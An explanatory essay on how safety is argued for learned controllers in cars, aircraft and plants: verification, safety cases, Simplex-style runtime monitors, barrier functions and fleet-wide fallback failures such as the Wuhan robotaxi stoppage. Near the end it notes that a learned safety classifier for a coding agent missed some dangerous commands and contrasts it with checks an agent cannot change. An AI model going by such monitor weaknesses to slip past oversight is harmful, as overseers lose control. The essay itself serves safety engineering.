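DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, requires engineers to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and to test that code. For the most critical software, they must also show that every condition in a decision can change the result. Suppose a program brakes if an obstacle is within 50 metres and getting closer. Three tests are enough to show this. The program should brake when both conditions are true, but not when only the first or only the second is true. If it passes, and nothing else in the program affects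 the brakes, engineers have good reason to trust it.

The method fails for a neural network. The code is short and repetitive, and mostly multiplies and adds numbers in the same order for every image. Processing a single photograph of an empty road can therefore run nearly every line. What the network recognises depends on the numbers set by training, so it can be dangerously wrong even when the code has no errors. An engineer cannot trace a requirement to particular numbers.

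Engineers use three kinds of evidence instead. The first is about the data. They write requirements for the training and test images, as they once did for the code. For example, they might require that the images include people in wheelchairs, at night and in rain, and that no more than one label in a thousand is wrong. The network must also never have trained on the test images, or it could pass by having memorised them.

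Robustness tests check whether small changes in the input cause the network to make errors. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines 15 kinds of damage to images, such as blur, fog and snow, each at five strengths. A network that recognises a pedestrian in a clear photograph but not in a slightly blurred one is unlikely to be safe on a vibrating car. These tests cover only the kinds of damage that their designers thought to include, and average results can hide a single change that makes the network fail, which an attacker would look for.

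Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody has tested. The best-known result comes from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), who applied a tool called Reluplex to 45 small networks designed to advise drones how to avoid other aircraft. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as a strong turn to the right.

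Each network has 300 units that are either on or off for a given input, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex rules out large groups of them at once. It proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. For another rule, it found an input that made the network give the wrong advice and that ordinary tests might never have found.

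Some of these proofs took hours, and a modern driving network is many thousands of times larger. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Newer tools can handle image networks with millions of adjustable numbers, but they usually prove something much narrower, for example that no tiny change in pixel brightness will alter the label the network gives to one particular photograph.

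Besides size, another obstacle is defining what to prove. "Near and approaching from the left" translates easily into numbers, but nobody can write down mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, which is largely why the car needs a learned component to recognize one. A safety proof also depends on accurate inputs. If the radar reports an aircraft on the wrong side, a verified network will give correct advice for the reported position, not the real one.

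### A small safety case

No single test is enough, so companies combine their evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Building a credible case for safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues) describes a safety case as a formal way for a company to explain how it decides that a car can drive on public roads without a person at the wheel.

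*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) starts a safety case with the claim that the vehicle can avoid posing an unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. It supports this claim with statistics on the whole fleet, as in Waymo's comparison with human drivers, and with an analysis of individual scenarios, including the risk from those nobody has yet identified. A company needs both because a good average can hide a dangerous situation and a list of scenarios may be incomplete.

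In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a six-stage method for building a safety argument for a learned component. Developers first establish what the component does in the wider system and which hazards it could contribute to. They turn those hazards into specific requirements, then justify the data, the training, the testing and the installation in the real system. At every stage they write part of the argument and attach the evidence for it.

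The example below applies this approach to a hypothetical robotaxi's pedestrian detector. The car travels at up to 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second. It takes one second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs about 54 metres to stop.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a pedestrian at 60 metres is early enough | The car can stop in 54 metres | Braking tests on a dry and a wet track | Worn tyres could use up the 6-metre margin |
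| The data represent the streets where the car will drive | The images cover every condition in the operational design domain | A count of images by weather, light and type of pedestrian | There are few wheelchair users |
| The detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000 | Its error rate in testing predicts its error rate on the road | No misses in 30,000 encounters that it had not trained on | The test encounters may be easier than those on the road |
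| The detector works as well in the car as in the laboratory | The car uses the same software and checks its own cameras | A million miles with trained operators on board | A dirty lens may pass the check |

The third claim uses the same formula as the death rate. With no misses in 30,000 encounters, the company can be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. But the encounters have to be independent of each other. A thousand frames of one man crossing a road count as one encounter, because a detector that recognises him in one frame will probably recognise him in the next.

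If 300 of the encounters involved wheelchair users, the same formula shows only that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 100 wheelchair users. The overall claim is still true, but the upper limit on the miss rate is a hundred times higher for this group. The company can collect more examples, or lower the car's speed until it has enough. Without the column for doubts, a reader might see only the 30,000 clean results and overlook this gap.

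The case also covers only the detector. In Tempe, Uber's software detected the pedestrian in good time but failed at the later steps. A full case would need similar claims for prediction, planning, braking and remote support, and an argument that the parts work together. Waymo (2025) uses twelve criteria to judge whether its cars are ready, and acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how to build such a case.

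UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, comes closest to a common checklist for the whole vehicle. It lists topics that a safety case must address, along with common mistakes, and requires an independent assessor to review the case. It sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate. After release, companies must keep measuring whether the claims in the safety case hold. For the pedestrian detector, that could mean counting how often a car first recognises someone at less than 60 metres.

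### Rules in force and on the way

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a standard for AI in road vehicles. The older standards cover harm caused by faults and harm that occurs without a fault, and ISO/PAS 8800 extends them to learned components. It sets requirements for data, training, testing and monitoring, and calls for an argument that the AI is safe. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a provisional document that ISO issues when an industry needs guidance before experts have agreed on a full standard. ISO must review it within three years. Companies can choose whether to follow ISO/PAS 8800, and regulators don't have to accept compliance as proof of safety.

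The UN's rules have more legal force. On 24 June 2026, its vehicle forum adopted rules that *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) calls the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, a safety case, and a way to monitor and report how the cars perform after release. The evidence has to combine virtual, track and road tests, according to the summary of the technical text in *ADS* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that Japan's representative told the forum the drafts relied more on these processes than on strict pass-or-fail tests. UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month of adoption, while the UK government expected early 2027. The difference may be because the forum adopted two separate legal instruments.

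Safety cases suit a technology that changes too quickly for fixed tests, and they give manufacturers no set test to train their cars to pass. But they require regulators who can judge a long technical argument, because an inspector who only checks that every chapter is present will learn very little about the car.

China released its own mandatory standard on 4 August 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers cars, buses and lorries with SAE Level 3 or 4 systems, but not automated parking, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers must carry out simulation, closed-course and road tests, and manage safety from design to use on the road. Level 3 cars must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. Companies must also explain the system's limits in manuals, on websites and on the car's displays, according to China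 Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). China had already given conditional approval to two Level 3 models in 2025.

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has moved more cautiously. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning describes "learning assurance", which adds steps for managing data and training to the usual software development process. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves the most independent systems for later. The safety argument therefore still relies partly on a pilot or controller, and people find it difficult to supervise a machine that rarely fails. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications based on this work and opened them for public comment. It plans a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

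### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

The main objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, made this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and proposed that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

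In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the work as a paperwork exercise and left many hazards unresolved. A careful safety case would have identified the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe.

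Haddon-Cave's review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having the people who operate the aircraft write them, and calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. Another reply to Leveson is that engineers can be just as optimistic when they fill in a checklist or interpret a crash statistic. A written argument at least lets an outsider check each step and find the weak ones, as Haddon-Cave did, though only after the accident.

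That defence works only if someone looks for the weak step before an accident. *Assurance 2.0* (Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, 2020) proposes that the people writing a safety case search for reasons why each claim might be false, and record how they dealt with each reason. The independent assessor that UL 4600 requires also helps, but the company usually chooses and pays the assessor. A separate team that earns credit for finding faults would have a stronger reason to look.

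A company can also state in advance which results would prove it wrong. When Waymo resumed freeway rides in July 2026 after its recall, any case for doing so had to include a claim that the cars would now recognise closed lanes. If the company had committed in writing to treat a single entry into a marked closure as disproving that claim and to end the rides, its freeway service would have stopped on 5 November, six days before California acted.

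## Limits and fallbacks while the system runs

No safety case can cover every situation a system will meet, so engineers also build in protections that act during operation. In May 2016, one such protection saved a student pilot over Arizona. The student fainted in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A computer program rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up as the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted "recover" over the radio for the third time. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

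*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce runtime assurance, which means checking a system's actions as it runs and switching to a simpler, trusted controller when a limit is near. A person was flying the F-16, but the method works equally well with a neural network in control, because the program checked only where the aircraft was heading, not how the pilot had chosen that course.

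### A small checker around a complex controller

Engineers cannot prove that a large neural network will always act safely, but they can often prove it for a short program. If the short program can overrule the network, the system's safety depends mainly on that program. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for self-driving cars, calls such a program a small trusted base.

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. In a robotaxi approaching a stopped lorry, its four parts would work like this:

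- **Untrusted controller.** A neural network drives the car. It performs well, but nobody has proved that it is safe.
- **Monitor.** A short program tracks the car's speed and its distance from the lorry.
- **Switching rule.** If the network's next command would leave the car unable to stop in time, the rule gives control to the backup.
- **Trusted backup.** A simple controller brakes in a straight line. It could never drive across a city, but engineers can analyse everything it does.

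Engineers had already applied the idea to remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics, according to *S3A* (2012). The paper extends it to security by running the monitor and backup on a separate chip, so malicious software that takes over the main controller cannot switch them off.

The design also makes software updates easier, because a company that retrains its driving network does not have to prove again that the braking backup works. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, since a car that relied on emergency braking every few minutes would be little use. They also advise against adding a monitor where a simple controller could do the whole job, because every extra part can fail or give an attacker another way in.

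The switching rule is the hardest part to design. It has to hand control to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident. If a car is two feet from a wall at 100 mph, no backup can stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls situations "recoverable" if the backup can still keep the system safe. It adds a safety margin at the edge of these situations because a computer checks only at intervals. A car moving at 20 metres per second with ten checks a second covers 2 metres between checks, so the backup has to take over at least 2 metres before the last point at which it could still stop the car in time.

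Designers also have to decide when the backup should return control to the network. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, the network may steer straight back toward the danger, and the car will jerk between braking and accelerating. The F-16 program avoids this by continuing its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

A simple backup may be too crude for some tasks, such as steering several robots past each other. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to prove the backup safe in advance. The backup produces a complete plan that ends in a safe state, and the monitor checks this plan before the main controller may act. If the backup later fails to find a new safe plan, the system follows the last one that passed. In a case study, neural networks steering groups of F-16s occasionally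 gave unsafe commands, but the method provably prevented collisions. The proof relies on an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

### A braking limit in numbers

A control barrier function is a formula that gives a positive number when a system is safe, zero at the limit and a negative number beyond it. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, describes uses ranging from car safety systems to a robot walking across stepping stones. For a car approaching a stopped lorry, a simple version is

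h = d − v² / (2a)

where d is the distance to the lorry, v is the car's speed and a is the strongest braking the road allows. The second term is the stopping distance, so h is the distance to spare. With d = 60 metres, v = 20 metres per second and a = 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 33 metres to stop and h is about 27 metres.

A Simplex monitor could wait until h was nearly zero and then brake as hard as possible. A barrier function allows a gentler response, because it can limit how quickly the car uses up its spare distance:

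dh/dt ≥ −γ · h

The constant γ sets how cautious the car is. If the car's acceleration is u, then h changes at a rate of −v − (v/a) · u, which in this example is −20 − 3.33u. With γ = 0.5 per second, h may fall by at most 13.3 metres per second, so u can be at most −2, and the car has to start braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, while still 60 metres away. With γ = 1, it could still speed up at 2 metres per second squared, but it would have to brake harder later. Once h reaches zero, the rule permits only full braking, whatever the value of γ.

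The software selects the permitted command closest to the network's command. If the network's command would hold the speed steady and γ is 0.5, the car brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If the network's command is to brake harder than that, the software does not change it.

In the mathematical model, the rule guarantees that the car will not hit the lorry. The proof is correct, but it relies on more grip than a wet road may have. If the strongest possible braking on a wet road is 3 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 67 metres and h is about −7. A car that brakes as hard as it can from 60 metres away will then hit the lorry at about 23 km/h.

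Delays and measurement errors also use up the margin. Each row of this table adds one problem to those above it.

| Problem | h on a dry road (a = 6) | h on a wet road (a = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 m | −7 m |
| The brakes respond half a second late | 17 m | −17 m |
| The lorry is 3 m closer than the sensor reports | 14 m | −20 m |
| The car is travelling at 21 m/s, not 20 | 10 m | −27 m |

Designers can allow for such errors by requiring the limit to hold for the worst combination in a stated range. Hobbs and colleagues describe methods for calculating this while the system runs. Allowing for the worst case lowers performance. With 60 metres to stop and no other errors, a car that assumes a dry road can travel at up to 97 km/h, while one that always assumes a wet road has to stay below 68 km/h. A car could estimate the grip as it drives and adjust its speed, but then its safety would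 depend on the estimate.

None of these margins helps if the perception software misses the lorry, because the monitor would then treat the road as clear and let the car continue. *Certified Control* proposes that the main controller supply evidence with each proposed action, such as lidar readings showing that the lane ahead is empty. A small monitor checks the evidence, which is much easier than interpreting the whole scene. This works well for a solid obstacle such as a lorry, but it would be much harder to write a simple check for whether a police officer is waving traffic through.

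### Why the F-16 system waits

A monitor that intervenes too early can also fail, because people will switch it off. One F-16 pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch off the ground-collision system. Its designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third.

To decide when the system should act, researchers had pilots fly toward the ground at different speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers set the system to roll and pull up only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before it would be too late to avoid the ground. An alert pilot would already have acted by then. Pilots can reduce the safety margin further for low flying or turn the system off.

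The system also has to check itself for faults. If its navigation sensors failed and it registered up as down, it could roll the aircraft over and pull it into the ground. It therefore stays inactive when a part it depends on has failed. It is also inactive during landing and mid-air refuelling. These restrictions leave some flights unprotected, but a sudden pull-up in those conditions could itself cause an accident.

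### Learned controllers in a chemical plant and a fighter

In early 2022 two Japanese companies, the control equipment maker Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR, let a learned controller run part of a working chemical plant. It operated a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them. The test lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February, according to Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant*. Staff had been adjusting the valves by hand because existing automatic controllers could not handle this part of the process.

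Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the controller's reinforcement-learning algorithm in 2018. Valve World's *Yokogawa & JSR use AI to control a chemical plant* reports that the controller maintained product quality and kept the liquid in the column at an appropriate level.

Yokogawa (2022) said the test confirmed that this kind of AI "can be safely applied in an actual plant", which is a strong conclusion to draw from 840 hours. Even if nothing dangerous happened in that time, the formula used for road deaths shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that dangerous failures occur less than once every 280 hours. Chemical plants usually have a separate system that shuts equipment down when a pressure or temperature passes a fixed limit, whichever controller is in charge, and that system is a much better reason for confidence than the test.

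The plant kept using the controller. ENEOS Materials, which had taken over that part of JSR's business, officially adopted it in 2023, according to Yokogawa (2023). The company said the controller used about 40 percent less steam than manual control. Yokogawa also began selling the technology as a service for other plants, and in 2025 it reported that several of its learned controllers were working together at a Saudi gas plant. These reports come from the supplier, but regular use through changes of season and a maintenance shutdown is better evidence than a short trial.

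The US military tested learned controllers in an experimental F-16 called the X-62A. In 2023 the controllers flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could take over at any time, but DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said they never had to during the dogfights. The safety pilots served as both the monitor and the backup. Unlike a commuter supervising a car, they were trained for the job and expected trouble on a short flight.

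### When stopping is dangerous

For a robotaxi that cannot continue, reaching a minimal-risk condition usually means stopping. An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its backup system might fly it in circles over a clear area, but only until the fuel runs out. A spacecraft can wait in an orbit that stays clear of other objects. Some chemical reactions produce heat for hours after the supply of ingredients stops, so a plant that runs them has to keep its cooling pumps on even after an emergency shutdown.

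Driverless cars can also make things worse by stopping in the wrong place or by trying to move to a better one. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car started to pull over, which is normally a sensible way to clear the road. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

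California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

The car's fallback in this crash relied on the same perception software that had just assessed the situation incorrectly. A Simplex design with simple emergency braking would not necessarily have prevented the dragging, because the car had already stopped and the danger came from moving again. A rule that a car must stay still after hitting anything would have protected the woman. But on a freeway, the same rule could leave a car with a minor scrape stopped in fast traffic. One compromise is to keep the car still until a remote operator has looked through its cameras, but this requires a working connection and an available operator.

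Two limits can also require opposite actions. Suppose a drone is about to hit a hillside, and the only way to climb clear would take it into closed airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system with separate monitors that deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, so it would avoid the hill and break the airspace rule. A single monitor that handled both limits together might have found a route that broke neither, but such monitors cost more and take longer to build. Separate monitors are easier to check one at a time, but engineers must also verify the program that chooses between them.

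Stopping partway can also cause harm when the system is a software agent, although it usually seems harmless. If an agent is moving customer records to a new database and stops after deleting the old copies but before checking the new ones, the company may lose the records. Database engineers solved this by grouping steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. But a database can't undo emails or payments, so the designers of an agent that also sends these have to decide in advance where it may safely stop.

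Many agents also lack a checker that meets the Simplex standard. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code is itself a learned component, and it missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the company's experiment. A fixed spending limit at a bank is much closer to a trusted monitor, because the bank can test it completely and the agent cannot change it.

### Limits that fail in a group

A proof about one vehicle usually includes assumptions about the others. Suppose two robotaxis are driving side by side on a three-lane road, with the middle lane empty between them. Each checks that the middle lane is clear, calculates that it can move over safely, assuming the other car will stay in its lane, and starts to do so. Both checks were correct at the time, but the cars are now heading for the same space.

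Small reactions can also grow as they pass along a line of cars. If the first car brakes at 1 metre per second squared and each car behind it brakes 20 percent harder than the one in front, the tenth car behind the first has to brake at 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 metres per second squared. This is slightly more than the dry road in the earlier example allows. The effect occurs on real roads. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2021), in *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, tested seven car models and found that all of their systems amplified such disturbances.

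Engineers can set limits for a whole group if its members share information. The Robotarium, a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, lets people anywhere submit programs to control a group of small robots. Its staff cannot check every program for mistakes, so a barrier function adjusts the robots' movements just enough to prevent collisions. An overhead camera system tracks every robot's position, and one set of rules covers all of them.

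*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* instead gives each agent its own backup and switching rule. This avoids relying on a central computer, but the agents still need compatible rules. Robotaxis from competing companies share the road with each other and with human drivers, and none of them has access to the others' plans. Each car therefore has to leave a larger margin, or the companies have to agree on common behaviour, such as which car gives way when two are trying to enter the same lane.

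### One fault, every fallback at once

A group can also fail without its members interacting, when one event affects them all. If 1,000 robotaxis each spend 1 percent of their time stopped and waiting for help, and their problems are unrelated, about 10 will be stopped at any moment and hardly ever more than 20, which a city can cope with. But if one event affects every car, all 1,000 may stop together. Testing one car at a time cannot reveal this danger, because each car may be doing exactly what its designers intended.

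On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so many requests arrived at once that some cars waited for answers and added to the traffic jams. The company eventually suspended its service in the area and had the cars pull over and park.

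Waymo had introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. Requesting help was probably safer for each car, but hundreds of simultaneous requests caused a problem for the city. The company has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. This reduces the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check from some decisions. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had also knocked out mobile networks, and warned that hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake or fire.

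A larger stoppage followed in China on the evening of 31 March 2026, when robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began to receive reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes passengers stranded for hours and videos of other vehicles running into the stopped cars. Police said nobody was injured. The doors could be opened from inside, but Reuters reported that some passengers hesitated to get out.

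The cause is still uncertain. Police called it a system failure. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Phoenix, says that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers and that this triggered their minimal-risk response, making them stop where they were. One passenger said customer service had described a network fault, which fits this explanation. Baidu had not published the cause or its fixes by early September, according to the Chinese news site FintecDaily (2026).

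If the commentary is right, a fallback meant to protect one car created a new danger on the city's ring roads. Stopping in lane when a car loses its connection may be reasonable on a quiet street, but on an elevated highway it leaves passengers with nowhere safe to walk and other drivers with little time to react. A car whose cameras and brakes still work could drive to the next exit without help from the cloud.

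Chinese regulators seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. The commentary reports that a draft of a mandatory national standard, completed in June, requires cars to rely on their own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. China suspended new robotaxi permits after the Wuhan stoppage and resumed issuing them in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Apollo Go restarted in August in some outlying parts of Wuhan, where roads are simpler and there is less traffic to block.

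San Francisco had more trouble in July 2026, this time without a power cut. After the Fourth of July fireworks, dozens of Waymo cars were stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a large park. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A battery that is adequate for ordinary trips can run down when every road out is blocked, leaving the car unable to carry out any fallback.

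The mayor, Daniel Lurie, then asked California for statewide rules on how autonomous vehicles operate during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, a member of Congress proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

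A company can reduce the risk of a fleet-wide stoppage by installing new software on a few cars first, so that a faulty update does not stop the rest. It can also limit how many cars enter an area with few exits, and keep each car charged enough to get back through a traffic jam. It can simulate a network loss across the whole fleet, including the queue for remote staff. Using different backup software in different cars would make a shared fault less likely, but each version would need its own evidence of safety.

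Sometimes the best fallback is to take driverless cars off the road before a hazard arrives. In November 2026, Waymo cars caused traffic backups during flooding in San Francisco. When more storms approached the following week, the company suspended its entire service there from 4 a.m. on 23 November, with no return date, according to Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*. Waymo had time to bring its cars in because the storms were forecast, but a power cut or network loss comes without such warning, so cars already on the road have to reach a safe place by themselves.
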